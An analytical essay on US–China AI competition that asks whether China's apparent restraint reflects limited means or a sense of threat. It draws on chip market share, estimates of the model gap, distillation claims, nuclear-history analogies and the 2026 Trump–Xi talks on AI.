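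This favours the threat explanation, though a government planning a long race might do the same. Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34 percent in the first half of 2026, with Huawei at 28 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). But Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Nvidia's chips still dominate the training of the most advanced models. China therefore still depends on them.

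### How quickly could China catch up?

The gap between Chinese and American models is surprisingly small given the gap in chips. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models that anyone can download with the best public models from American companies. On 3 December 2026, the leading downloadable model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The American company Anthropic had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached it sooner with private models, so the real gap could be larger.

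The Asia Society estimates that China trails the United States in AI by two to three months, down from 12–14, and notes that the gap narrowed while the United States was tightening export controls. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports a performance gap of about 3 percent, the smallest on record. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) expects the trend to reverse, with Chinese models up to nine months behind. It attributes this to export controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on the output of another.

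Suppose China is three months behind the United States in AI and advancing at the same pace. On the constraint explanation, if the United States halved its pace, China would keep its own, gain half a month every month, and catch up in six months. If the United States stopped, China would catch up in three, so even a short pause could end the American lead in models. On the threat explanation, if the United States halved its pace, China might do the same, and the gap would stay at three months' worth of progress.

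What happens after China catches up depends on how much it has been copying. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, claims that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled one of its models, according to an article from the Institute for Law & AI. OpenAI published no evidence, but if the claim is true, Chinese companies may not be able to build the most advanced models from scratch. Dodge and Hochberg are almost certain that DeepSeek trained on the output of Western models. Copying would help explain how Chinese companies stay so close with so much less compute, although they also use Nvidia chips and have become good at making models efficient.

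If China's AI progress depends heavily on copying, China would probably catch up quickly during an American pause and then slow down, because it would have nobody left to copy and would still be short of chips. From outside, the slowdown would look a lot like restraint. Foreign observers of China's nuclear arsenal also had difficulty telling restraint from a lack of means.

### Is China racing?

There is good evidence that China wants to lead in AI. Its State Council set a goal years ago of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its reported spending on data centres is consistent with that goal. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China supports international limits because it is behind and would gain if others slowed down while it sped up. Their argument adds a claim of deception to what the constraint explanation predicts.

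Other analysts think Americans have misread China's aims. An article in The Wire China argues that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. Brookings finds that some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about AGI, but that policymakers and most of the industry care more about making models efficient, getting people to use AI, and building it into machines. This view resembles the restraint explanation, in that China would consider its AI sufficient once it was useful across the economy.

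But Brookings attributes these priorities partly to China's limited access to compute and capital. Stanford University figures reported by Futurism put private investment in AI in 2025 at $258.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure leaves out state money, but a ratio of 21 to 1 is still very large. A country that lacks the means to race for AGI has good reason to decide that AGI shouldn't be its goal. As with Deng's small arsenal, it isn't clear whether China would keep these priorities if it had greater means.

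Some of China's apparent restraint on AI may come from disbelief. Delaney writes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. China's leaders in 1964 knew that nuclear weapons worked and could still decide that a few were enough. Leaders who aren't racing to build AI because they doubt it will lead to superintelligence might start as soon as they change their minds. An American slowdown that came with loud warnings about superintelligence could help convince them, though it might also persuade them that the technology is too dangerous to rush.

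Both sides of this argument could be right, because leading in AI and being first to AGI are different goals. If the United States paused only its most powerful models, a China focused on factories and robots might not change its plans.

### The talks of September and November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have discussed AI several times this autumn without agreeing to slow it down. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that AI should stay "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's long-standing opposition to guardrails. The two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents, but Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would count. According to China's account, reported in Stan's *‘Always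 under human control’* (2026), the countries can jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said American companies needed to keep their lead.

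Xi's openness to limits doesn't favour any one explanation. A leader might be open to them because he wanted only a certain amount of AI, because he was behind and hoped they would hold back the Americans, or because he feared what the Americans were building. As with its 1982 offer to join nuclear cuts, China also gives up very little by being open to limits while the other side is unlikely to accept them. An offer to limit Chinese models in exchange for a limit on American ones would be more informative. Delaney thinks China would probably make such a trade if it feared superintelligence enough to consider sabotaging American data centres.

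The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods matter most for the threat explanation, because they could help each government learn what the other has. The export controls may outweigh them. The United States issued its rule on rented chips on the day Trump left for Asia. If it slowed its own AI while making chips even harder for China to get, Beijing could easily conclude that the United States wanted to keep China in second place, and a government driven by fear would then have little reason to slow down.
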